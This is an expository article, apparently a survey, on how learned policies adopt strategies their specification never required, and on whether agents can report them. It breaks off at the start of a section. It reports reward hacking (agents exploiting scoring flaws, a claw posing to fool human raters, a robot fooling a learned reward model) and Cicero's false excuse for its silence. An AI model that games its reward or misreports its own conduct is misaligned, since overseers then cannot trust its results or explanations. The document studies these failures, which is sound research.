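# Unspecified strategies in learned control policies, and whether agents can report them

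## Policies, strategies and what it means to report one

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into what it does. The agent may be a robot arm, a car, a program that plays a video game or a language model, and the rule is usually a neural network whose weights are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. The developers supply a specification: a reward or a set of demonstrations, along with training environments and instructions. The specification defines the result the policy should reach but mostly leaves open the strategy, meaning the inputs, intermediate steps and aims that actually cause the policy's actions. An unspecified strategy is one that the specification neither required nor ruled out. Anyone who wants to predict how a system will behave in a new situation needs to know its strategy. The obvious shortcut is to ask the system, but whether that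 works depends on what the system can say and on what produces its answers.

### How training produces a policy

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each available action a in state s. The state can be the joint angles and velocities of a robot arm or the raw pixels of a game screen (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). At each step the agent observes the state, acts, receives a numerical reward and enters a new state.

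Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward over a whole run. The return is the sum of those rewards, with later ones usually counting for less, and the expected return is its average over everything that chance might bring:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here R(s_t, a_t) is the reward at step t, T is the number of steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, while if γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. Widely used policy gradient methods calculate how each weight contributed to the actions taken, then adjust the weights to make an action more or less likely (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Actions that precede high returns become more common.

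Imitation learning can do without a reward. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, uses a record of states and an expert's actions in them to train the network to predict the expert's action, as an image classifier learns to predict a label. Its known weakness is that small errors carry the policy into states the expert never visited, where it has no examples to copy and makes more mistakes. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a standard remedy in which the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for the states it reached, and the learner retrains on the enlarged record.

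That remedy supplies more of the expert's actions but not the reasons for them, which nobody can reliably infer from the actions alone. Inverse reinforcement learning is a separate method for inferring the reward that an expert was pursuing, but many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. As Gammelli and colleagues point out, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration.

### Why equal returns leave the strategy open

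Expected return depends on a policy's actions and the states they lead to, not on why the policy chose those actions. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward for reaching the loading bay, and in every training run the bay has a yellow sign above it. A policy that heads for the bay and a policy that heads for yellow signs take the same steps and earn the same return. The sign is a proxy for the intended goal, meaning that it coincides with the goal in training but may not do so later. Even with more training in the same building, the reward would not distinguish the two policies.

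When several strategies perform equally well in training, something else must determine which one the network learns. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute the outcome to the network's inductive biases, meaning its built-in leaning towards some solutions over others, and to chance, such as its random initial weights.

Chance can play a surprisingly large part. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) used a simulated taxi that must deliver passengers without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs, recorded its actions, and trained 100 networks to imitate that record, changing only the random seed. They then compared the resulting policies exactly with a model checker, a program that works through every relevant state the taxi can reach. Of the 100 networks,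 82 completed all five jobs with certainty and behaved identically, but they did not all rely on the same inputs. When the researchers ranked the ten input features by how strongly a small change in each affected the output, the fuel level came second for some networks and the taxi's position came second for others.

The team then gave more jobs to five policies that had been indistinguishable. The table shows each policy's probability of completing all the jobs.

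| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 |

The experiment does not link any particular ranking of inputs to any particular failure, and the printed rankings are fairly similar (all put the same feature first). It is therefore weak evidence about what each network was doing internally, but strong evidence that perfect, identical behaviour in training does little to determine behaviour elsewhere. These networks learned by imitation, but a reward for finishing five jobs would also have given all five networks the same score.

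### A wrong reward, or a right reward with several solutions

One source of unspecified strategies is a mistake in the reward. If designers reward something that tends to accompany what they want, the policy with the highest return may be one that earns the reward without doing the intended task. This is called reward hacking. Training then pushes the policy towards the unwanted strategy, and more training makes the problem worse.

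The other source is the tie just described, which can arise even when the reward is correct. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent in a three-dimensional world that earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which it does not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited them in a wrong order. The agent kept following the new bot as it accumulated penalties, even though its observations included its own past reward.

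This is goal misgeneralization, which means acting competently in a new situation towards a goal other than the intended one. Competence is essential to the definition. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is an ordinary breakdown. Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour fits some other goal well and that the agent has the abilities it would need for the intended one. The network does not have to contain an explicit goal.

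The two sources call for different repairs. In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward for collecting apples, lost it when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. When trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, it kept gathering shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. An agent trained with the same reward on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost perfectly. Varied training can break this kind of tie between strategies, but a wrong reward has to be rewritten. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system can have both faults at once.

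An unspecified strategy can also be good. Engineers use learning largely because good controllers are hard to design by hand, and a strategy they did not foresee may be what they wanted. The second taxi policy was not required to handle a sixth and seventh job, but it did, and the reasons it succeeded were as unspecified as the reasons the third policy failed.

### How researchers find out what a policy is doing

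The most direct method is a counterfactual test, which changes one thing in the situation to see whether the behaviour changes as it would under the supposed strategy. Swapping the expert bot for a misleading one was such a test. A counterfactual test needs a good guess about the strategy beforehand, and an importance map can suggest one. The map marks which parts of an input most affected the network's output, and on a game screen it looks like a heat map laid over the image.

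Two further methods examine the network's internal activity. A probe is a small model that learns to read information, such as the distance to the nearest wall, from that activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the policy may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers carry out an intervention, in which they change the internal activity and observe whether the behaviour changes.

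Researchers can also copy a policy into a form that people can read, such as a decision tree, a list of rules or a short program. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 34 works that do this, 17 of them with decision trees. In the taxi result, 82 networks agreed on every action but weighted their inputs differently, so a tree that reproduces a network's actions may not reproduce its strategy.

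### Report and access

All these methods study the policy from outside. A self-report, by contrast, is the model's own description of its behaviour or strategy, given on request. The taxi network cannot give one, because its only outputs are four directions of travel, picking up and dropping off, and no sequence of those describes anything. A network that plays a video game by choosing joystick moves cannot give one either.

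A system that produces text has the means to report its strategy but may lack access to it. An agent has access to its strategy if the internal state that drives its actions also shapes its report. Suppose a driving model brakes at a crossing and outputs "the light is red", but its policy is to brake whenever the car in front does. The light is red, and most drivers would brake for it. A text generator with general knowledge of driving would therefore produce the same sentence from the same image, without any connection to the internal state that caused the braking.

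An agent can report its strategy correctly without having access to it, because it may be able to infer the answer from general knowledge. A run of correct reports in ordinary situations therefore proves little. Reports are more informative when general knowledge and the real strategy would lead to different answers. An experimenter can create such cases by giving a model an unusual strategy, or by altering its internal state while the visible situation stays the same. A report that changes to match is evidence of access. When a model writes its reasons before acting, a related question is whether those reasons are faithful, meaning that they reflect the process that produced the action.

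### What people can report about their own aim

Access can be partial, and a task from the psychology of movement shows how to measure this in people. In *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task*, Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry (2014) had participants slide a pen across a tablet to land a cursor on a target, with a monitor hiding the hand. After some normal trials, and without warning, the cursor began to travel 45° counterclockwise of the hand's direction. To hit the target, participants now had to move 45° clockwise of it, and over 320 trials they largely learned to. In two of the four groups, a ring of numbered landmarks surrounded the target, and participants named the number they were aiming for before each reach.

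People reported aiming well to the side of the target, but not far enough to account for where their hands went. The remainder is adaptation that they could not report:

unreported adaptation = direction of the hand − reported aim

By the end it came to about 26° for participants who saw the cursor only at the end of each reach, and about 34° for those who saw the cursor throughout. In a later experiment, reported in *Visuomotor Learning Generalizes Around the Intended Movement*, the hand moved at 45.0° but the reported aim was 23.6°, which left about 21° unreported. The participants described part of their strategy and did not know there was another part.

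As a check that did not rely on verbal reports, Taylor and colleagues also removed the cursor and the landmarks and told people to reach straight for the target. Hands in the two reporting groups still veered off by about 21° and 26°, somewhat less than the subtraction estimates. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to forgetting during the short break and the first few reaches. Across individuals, however, the two measures correlated only weakly (0.36). In *Measures of Implicit and Explicit Adaptation Do Not Linearly Add*, ‘t Hart, Taqvi and colleagues (2024) later tested the assumption behind the subtraction in several ways and concluded that it fails. The evidence for an unreported part still looks solid, but its exact size in degrees is uncertain.

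Asking for the report initially increased how far participants shifted their reaches. Over the first eight rotated trials, the reporting groups shifted by 11° to 12° and the silent groups by 5° to 7°. The difference had disappeared by the end of training.

Practice does not seem to make the unreported part of adaptation reportable. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, 12 people practised for an hour a day, and the unreported part averaged 16.7° on the first day and 13.9° on the fifth. Practice may even make strategies harder to report. Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, observe that people may become unable to put a strategy into words once it is fully stored in long-term memory.

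Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, found that people can fail to report some of their choices of action, as well as the automatic fine-tuning of their muscles. They delayed the cursor by 1.5 seconds, which nearly abolishes the fine-tuning, and increased the rotation by half a degree at a time. When told to reach straight for the target, participants were still 10° to 14° off. A warning about the rotation shrank this remaining error by about 6°, while a remark that people's movements tend to drift enlarged it by about 9°. The researchers infer that people drop the correction they attribute to the apparatus and keep the one they attribute to their own bodies. After a sudden 70° rotation, the same instruction had worked almost at once, which is evidence against the objection that participants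 had simply failed to switch off a deliberate strategy.

In the aim-report task, the report and the movement are both angles, so an experimenter can subtract one from the other. This is rarely possible with machines. For example, a sentence about why a car braked shares no unit with the braking, so researchers have to establish the car's strategy by other means before they can judge the sentence.

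## Agents that earn the reward in a way nobody asked for

Most agents that play games or control robots output only moves, so researchers must infer their strategies from their behaviour. Sometimes this is easy because the behaviour is obviously absurd. In a 2016 example, a boat-racing agent kept circling a lagoon and hitting the same three targets, scoring about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Researchers have long shared such stories informally, often without enough detail for anyone to check them.

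### A collection of 26 accounts

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 of these stories, covering the work of more than 100 researchers. The collectors asked for first-hand accounts on social media and through professional networks, and approached some researchers directly. Sixteen of the accounts are new, and the other ten come from interviews, blog posts and papers. For some of the published cases, the collectors went back to the original researchers for details. This guards against exaggeration in retelling, though much still depends on the memory of the people who ran the experiments. The collection mostly leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so in nearly every case the researchers were trying to do something else.

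The collection cannot show how often such things happen, because the call asked only for cases in which AI had surprised its creators. Training runs that went as planned were not collected, so there is no total to compare the 26 with. The collection can show that a behaviour occurs and that different methods produce it independently. In one account, a simulated humanoid that was supposed to find varied ways of walking fell over and slid along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. Years earlier, a different algorithm had produced a six-legged robot that moved upside down without using its feet. Dharna and colleagues conclude that such behaviour is the rule for AI agents, but a collection of surprises cannot establish that.

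Experiments with deliberately planted flaws give more evidence about how often agents find exploits. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated task with a region where the agent could tamper with its own reward, as if by holding down a button. Random movements were very unlikely to lead to the exploit, but a standard learning algorithm consistently found it when the target in a training episode happened to lie inside that region. The chance of an exploit therefore depends heavily on whether the agent ever reaches the flaw during training, which varies by task.

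### Flaws in the reward

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent earns it by following the scoring rules in a way that misses their purpose. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the environment is too loosely constrained, so a bug or omission lets the agent bypass the task. Designers usually fix the first kind by changing the reward and the second by changing the environment.

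Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Red*. Because real progress in the game is rare, he added a reward for seeing something new. The program stored reduced copies of past screens and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them. The agent quickly left its starting room, but then it stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and walking characters kept producing screens that counted as new. Whidden raised the novelty threshold so that these animations no longer counted, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

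A reward based on human judgement can also be flawed. In a 2017 project at OpenAI, researchers trained a robot claw to grasp objects by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. An algorithm inferred the reward from their choices. The people saw the scene from a single viewpoint, and the agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

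Clips that looked like a grasp won the comparison, and training made the behavior that produced them more common. This could happen without the agent having any notion of a viewer, though Dharna and colleagues call it deception.

### Gaps in the environment

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge consists of small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, with a separate learned agent controlling each unit on one side. Its designers rewarded the agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Some enemies have shields that recover with time, and the agents learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and then damage them again. The reward was flawed because damage was only a proxy for winning.

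In other runs the team did not use these intermediate rewards. The reward went up during training, and the researchers assumed that the agents were learning to fight. They then saw that the units were running out of the area the learned agents controlled. There, the game's built-in computer player took over and fought the battle for them quite well. The team changed the boundary so that the built-in player no longer took over.

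If the team had instead added a penalty for leaving the area, Dharna and colleagues would have classified the same behaviour as a case of flawed rewards. Their classification is useful for choosing a repair, but it explains little about what happens inside the agent. In both sets of runs, the agents learned whatever raised the reward, and nothing in the rising reward showed that anything was wrong.

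An unusually high score can be a sign that an agent has found an unintended strategy. In *NetHack*, a text-based dungeon game, one standard research task is to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with an extra reward based on a language model's judgements of what looks like progress. It succeeded 40% of the time, far better than any earlier result, so they examined the recorded games. The agent was staying on the first level, where it hunted and ate a monster called a yellow mold. Eating it causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance. Eventually a monster next to the agent would look like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as reaching the Oracle.

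Earlier agents had missed this loophole. The researchers suspect that their extra reward made the agent explore more thoroughly and so encounter rarer features of the game. If they are right, the failure of weaker agents to find exploits in an environment is poor evidence that it has none.

### Move 37 and the fusion reactor

The same kind of training also produces strategies that people are glad to have. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned partly by playing against itself, with winning as the aim. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, it played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line of the board at move 37. Go players learn to play this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. Some thought the operator had made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

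David Silver, who led the work, describes the learning process as millions of small discoveries, each kept because it helped to win. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Professional players now study AlphaGo Zero's sequences, and Dharna and colleagues cite research which found that human play has improved since. Nobody had to fix anything, because winning is what a Go player wants. The agents that left the StarCraft battlefield also found an unexpected way to win, but theirs was an exploit because the researchers wanted them to learn to fight.

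A team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. The network kept the plasma stable, which the physicists had doubted was possible, but it did so partly with coils that served another purpose, and this put the machine under mechanical strain. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team never to use it again, because they feared something would break. The team removed the network's access to those coils and retrained it, and the new version controlled the plasma without the strain. Nobody had written into the specification that the controller should avoid straining the machine, probably because an engineer would not have needed to be told.

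None of these agents could explain what it was doing. After Move 37, the commentator in DeepMind's London office paused in surprise, and the staff around him spent the next hour or two discussing what the program's plan might be. Any reasons they found for the move were their own reconstructions.

Several systems in the collection could write, but their explanations were not necessarily reliable. Cicero, which Meta built in 2022, plays the board game *Diplomacy*, in which players negotiate in ordinary language before moving their armies. Its developers tied its messages to its actual plans, so it generally did not lie about them. A filter then removed any message that would harm its position. When Cicero was about to betray an ally, the filter removed every honest message, so the ally received none. In the next round, Cicero would often apologize for not seeing the ally's message in time.

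The excuse was false, since the filter had caused the silence. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, presumes that Cicero produced it because people in its training data often write such things after a silence. If he is right, the excuse was a plausible sentence drawn from general knowledge, unconnected to the cause of the behaviour.

### Robots that depart from their demonstrations

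Many newer robot policies are vision-language-action models, which are built on a model of images and text. They take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers usually train them first to imitate recorded demonstrations. Some developers then use reinforcement learning to reward the policy for completing the task. Because this reward depends only on the result, the policy can replace the demonstrated method with a different one.

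*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior in a pair of simulated robot arms. One task was to put a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the arm grasped the can, moved it and set it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can into place without grasping it. The same change appeared in a task that involved putting one object beside another. The researchers call the new movement a "pushcut". Success on the can task rose from 28.1% to 61.2%, and the average over 12 tasks rose from 38.3% to 68.8%.

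The reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else. The policy makes a group of attempts from the same starting point, and the training algorithm scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

Here R_i is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.7, which makes its actions more likely, and each failure scores about −0.6, which makes its actions less likely. A successful push and a successful grasp in the same group get the same score. But if pushes succeed more often, they get positive scores more often, and over many rounds pushing can displace grasping.

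The researchers had also made it easier for the policy to depart from the demonstrations by increasing the randomness of its actions during training and removing a common penalty that keeps a policy close to a fixed earlier version. They hoped for new strategies but had no particular one in mind. Whether pushing is better than grasping depends on things the reward did not measure, such as whether the can is open and full. All the reported pushing happened in simulation, and the team tried four other tasks on physical arms. The policy is built on a language model, but in this experiment it output only codes for movements, so it could not report that it had stopped grasping.

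The demonstrations did not include the movement, but the policy may already have made it occasionally before reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen actions that the policy sometimes takes. In the first version of the paper, *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), policies that had seen no demonstrations of five tasks never succeeded at them, before or after reinforcement learning. With 100 demonstrations per task, reinforcement learning raised success on the can task from 9.4% to 51.6%.

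*Many Ways to Succeed* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined this more directly with two other robot models. It compared policies before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 256 attempts from each of 32 starting situations for one of the models. The policy trained only by imitation needed many more attempts to produce a success, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts grew. Much of the successful behaviour was apparently already present before reinforcement learning but rarely appeared. Running the imitation-trained policy on the can task a few hundred times and looking for pushes could show whether this was also true of the pushing.

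The same study found that reinforcement learning made the policies' behaviour more uniform overall, while their successful attempts became more varied. This makes sense if training removes many similar failures and brings out several ways of succeeding. A reward of 1 or 0 does not encourage that variety, so the researchers added a bonus for successful attempts that differed from others with the same starting point. They were rewarding strategies they had not specified, hoping that some would still work when conditions changed. On a physical two-armed robot, average success under unfamiliar conditions rose from 64% to 75%.

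Reinforcement learning can also shorten a robot's movements. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning*, trained a simulated arm on ten demonstrations per task and then with rewards. To open a window, the imitation-trained policy raised the arm, lowered it and moved it forward, while the reward-trained policy moved it straight to the handle. The reward-trained policy also closed a drawer without first finding the handle. The table gives the average number of steps in the fastest tenth of attempts.

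| Task | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 78.00 | 18.00 |
| Open drawer | 86.67 | 37.25 |
| Open window | 76.83 | 44.08 |
| Average of ten tasks | 66.62 | 42.17 |

In this case the training deliberately favored speed, though the designers left the policy to find the short routes itself. The discount factor made early success worth more, and the policy also learned to imitate its own successful attempts, provided they were no longer than the longest demonstration.

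### When a model judges the robot

In simulation, a program can check whether the can is next to the pot. That check is harder with a physical robot, so developers increasingly use a learned reward model, which scores the robot's performance from camera images and the instruction. The robot can then earn the reward by only appearing to succeed on camera, as the claw did, but with a neural network judging the images instead of a person.

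*CriticHack* (2026) tested the effect of training a robot policy on such scores, using the task of opening a particular drawer. Training against a reward model called Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the share of attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Other failures must therefore have fallen by about 21 points, replaced in roughly equal parts by successes and wrong-drawer openings. When the researchers repeated the training with the simulator's own check for task completion, only the success rate rose, which is strong evidence that the reward model caused the increase in wrong-drawer openings. The effect also appeared on a physical robot.

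Most of the original policy's failures made little progress, and Robometer scored them low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored well above them, so training favoured it over the other failures, even where opening the right drawer scored higher still. Developers can check for this problem before training by comparing the reward model's scores for the original policy's various failures.

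*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot policies, finds little work in robotics on how far a policy can train against a learned judge before the scores stop reflecting how well it does the task. Most of the evidence that a reward model resists exploitation comes from the people who built it. The survey proposes scoring the policy at regular intervals with both the judge used in training and a panel of others, since a policy that has only learned to score well with its training judge should score poorly with the panel. This works only if the judges have different weaknesses. In *CriticHack*, training against a second reward model also made the robot open the wrong drawer more often.

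## The Pong player that watches its opponent instead of the ball

Video of a robot opening the wrong drawer reveals its strategy. Other unintended strategies are not visible in training, because they produce the same good play as the intended one. One of these went unnoticed for years in Pong, one of the simplest games researchers use to test learning agents.

In Pong, each player slides a paddle up and down one side of the screen to return a ball, and wins a point when the ball gets past the other paddle. The learned agent controls one paddle and the game's built-in program controls the other. The first side to reach 21 points wins. Scores here are the agent's points minus the opponent's, so they run from −21 to 21.

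Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained ordinary deep agents on Pong. These neural networks receive the last four screens as images and output a move. The agents averaged 16.4, against 14.6 for a human reference player and −20.7 for random moves. Importance maps of such agents marked the ball and both paddles, the three things a sensible player would watch. Neither the score nor the map gave any reason for concern.

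### What an importance map leaves out

One common way to make an importance map is to blur a small patch of the screen, run the network again and record how much its output changes, then repeat across the whole image. The map shows which parts of the image affect the output, but not how the network uses them. The Pong maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle, which did affect the agents' moves. People who saw the maps assumed it mattered for the usual reason, that the agents were aiming shots away from the opponent.

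Researchers had reason to be careful when interpreting importance maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used these maps as evidence. Forty of them proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with any further experiment.

The researchers then tested some explanations of this kind by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a popular account holds that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim for it. The map highlighted the area around the tunnel. But when the researchers shifted all the bricks sideways, along with the tunnel, the highlighting grew weaker for shifts in one direction and stronger for shifts in the other. An agent that had learned to aim at tunnels should have responded to the tunnel wherever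 it was.

A second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the importance map often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, but the maps stayed much the same. If the map can look the same whether the agent plays well or badly, we can't use it alone to determine the agent's strategy. Atrey and colleagues recommend using importance maps to generate hypotheses to test, though nobody had proposed the right hypothesis for the Pong agent.

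### An agent built from readable parts

The guess came from a different kind of agent, which Delfosse and colleagues designed so that a person could read each stage of its decision. They built it in four steps:

1. **Extract the objects.** A program lists the objects on the screen, with their positions now and one step earlier, their sizes and their colours. The researchers took this list from the game's memory, which makes it almost free of errors.
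2. **Compute relations.** Fixed formulas turn the list into quantities such as an object's speed or the vertical distance between two objects.
3. **Train a small network.** The network receives these quantities instead of pixels and learns by reinforcement learning in the usual way.
4. **Distil the network into a decision tree.** A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. In a skiing game, for instance, one test checks whether the skier is more than 15 pixels from the left flag, and the branch ends in a turn to the right.

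The fourth step uses VIPER, an algorithm that applies the standard fix for drift in behavioural cloning, with the tree as the learner and the network as the expert.

Because every input has a name, a person can also delete one and retrain the agent. However, someone must choose the relations in advance. Without these relations, the tree-based agents did worse on six of the nine games tested, since a tree cannot easily compute a distance itself, as a network can.

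The tree-based agent scored an average of 17.2 on Pong. Its tree chose moves by comparing the heights of its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

Watching the opponent works because the built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a slight delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the researchers found a 99.6% correlation between the height of the opponent's paddle and the height of the ball. The correlation is probably somewhat lower in a good agent's games, because a good agent wins points by sending the ball where the opponent cannot reach it in time. The ball also flickers on the screen, which the researchers suggest made the paddle the more reliable signal.

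They then hid the opponent from the agents, though the opponent went on playing as before. The tree-based agent dropped to the level of random play, and so did the ordinary deep agents, whose maps had looked reasonable.

In a second altered version, the opponent returned the ball and then stood still until the agent hit it back. The researchers report that both versions cast doubt on the importance maps.

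Deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training again fixed the problem. The new agent averaged 17.5 on ordinary Pong and could also play with the opponent hidden. The second result is expected, since the two versions look identical to an agent that never receives the opponent's position. It does rule out one explanation for the earlier collapse, that Pong can't be played well without seeing the opponent.

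Adding a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also stopped the trained agents from relying on the opponent, even though they could still see it. The researchers added this reward mainly to help the agent find its first winning shots sooner, and it found one about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230. The original reward had favored watching the ball and watching the opponent equally, and the extra reward favored watching the ball.

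### How much the collapse proves

There is strong evidence that the tree-based agent watches its opponent instead of the ball. Anyone can read the tests in its tree, and that tree is the policy that played the games.

Nobody has such a tree for the deep agents, so the argument rests on how they behave when the game changes. Hiding the opponent removes the supposed cue, but it also produces a kind of image that was absent from the network's training. Atrey and colleagues warn, in their discussion of image edits, that a network's response to a picture the game could not have produced may mean very little. A deep agent that tracked the ball properly, and used the opponent only to choose its shots, might also have played badly when the opponent was hidden.

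Later results show that this worry is serious. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on 17 Atari games with small alterations. In Boxing, recolouring the player's character reduced one agent's score from 99 to −1. In Space Invaders, moving the protective shields sideways by a single pixel, which people often fail to notice, reduced another's from 4,173 to 1,314. Neither change removes information that a player needs. If changes this small can make a deep agent fail, the Pong agent's failure when it can't see its opponent is weak evidence about what it used the opponent for.

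The opponent that stops moving makes for a better test. All three objects are on the screen and look as they always did, and only the link between the opponent's height and the ball's is broken. An agent that follows the ball should do at least as well as before. Of the six deep agents that Blüml and colleagues tested in this way, five went from winning to losing heavily:

| Training method | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops moving |
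|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

The agent trained with IMPALA, which also had a more elaborate network, barely changed. All six agents trained on the same game with the same reward, so the shortcut is common but not inevitable. They had trained for 200 million frames, ten times as long as the agents in the 2024 experiments, and the extra training had not removed the problem.

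Some doubt remains even here, because an opponent standing still while the ball travels elsewhere is rare in ordinary play, though not a strange picture. The importance maps also marked the ball, so the deep agents were probably using it for something. The safest reading is that most of them depend on the opponent's movements to place their own paddle, but it is much less certain that they ignore the ball.

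Scores cannot provide further evidence of whether the agent follows the opponent or the ball, because it loses a point for a missed ball wherever its paddle was. A more direct test would hold the opponent at one height, send the ball to another and record which of the two the agent's paddle moves towards.

### The kangaroo that stays to fight

Pong's reward was sound, since the aim of the game is to score points. Delfosse and colleagues found a fault in the reward itself in Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo must climb to the top floor to free her joey from monkeys. The game also gives points for punching the monkeys. Agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch because, according to the researchers, punching earns more reward than climbing. They collected a respectable score without ever completing the level.

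They added a reward for moving towards the joey, left or right depending on the floor and upwards where possible, and the tree-based agents then completed the level. These agents also earned more of the game's own points, averaging 4,050 against 2,777 without the extra reward. This complicates the explanation, because it shows that the punching agents, at that stage of training, had learned a strategy that was easy to discover rather than the highest-scoring one.

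With longer training, the agent earns more points from punching but gets no closer to the joey. The PPO agent in the 2025 study scored 13,525 on ordinary Kangaroo. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, the kangaroo had a clear path to the joey, with fruit still to collect on the way. The agent scored 0. The five other agents, which had scored between 6,244 and 14,269, now scored between 0 and 81. An agent that relies on punching monkeys for its points should score nothing without them, so these results fit the supposed strategy better than a smaller drop would.

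### Altered games since the Pong result

An agent may do worse on a changed game because the new game is harder or because the agent adapts poorly, not because it had relied on a hidden shortcut. To address this objection, the 2025 study by Blüml and colleagues concentrated on changes that make a game easier for people, and checked this with about 130 volunteers. Each volunteer practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played an altered version. Scores were higher on the altered versions of 13 of the 15 games, including Pong with the opponent that stops and Kangaroo without monkeys. Practice may explain some of that rise, because volunteers always played the altered version last.

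The deep agents mostly did far worse. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When every car was parked, which makes crossing trivial, the DQN agent's score fell from 27 to 0 and the PPO agent's from 31 to about 8. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents overall, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

Agents with readable inputs did better but still not well. The tree-based design from the Pong work had the smallest overall loss, about 20%. Colour changes barely affect agents that work from lists of objects, but these agents still failed under most changes to a game's rules or movements. Named inputs make a shortcut easier to find and remove, but they don't prevent the agent from learning it.

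These comparisons show that shortcuts are probably widespread, but they seldom identify a specific one. In Freeway, for example, the score of 0 shows that the agent's strategy needed moving cars, but not whether the agent was timing its steps by them or had never learned to walk past a stationary one. Pong is unusual because someone had identified the strategy from a decision tree before testing it.

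The newest test bed, *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), makes such follow-up work quicker. It rewrites more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that thousands of copies can run at once on a graphics chip. Earlier tools could change only what the original game kept in its memory, while the new versions let researchers alter any rule, swap the ladders in Kangaroo or penalize punching. Researchers can also change any object's position between steps, which the direct Pong test would require.

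In a first round of tests on 15 games, agents trained on the normal versions again did worse on most of the altered versions. Agents also found the same shortcut in the rewritten Kangaroo as in the original, so the shortcut probably comes from the way the game awards points rather than from an accident of the old software.

### A second model that writes the explanation

Several groups have tried to supply the report that a game-playing agent cannot give, by having a language model write it from the outside.

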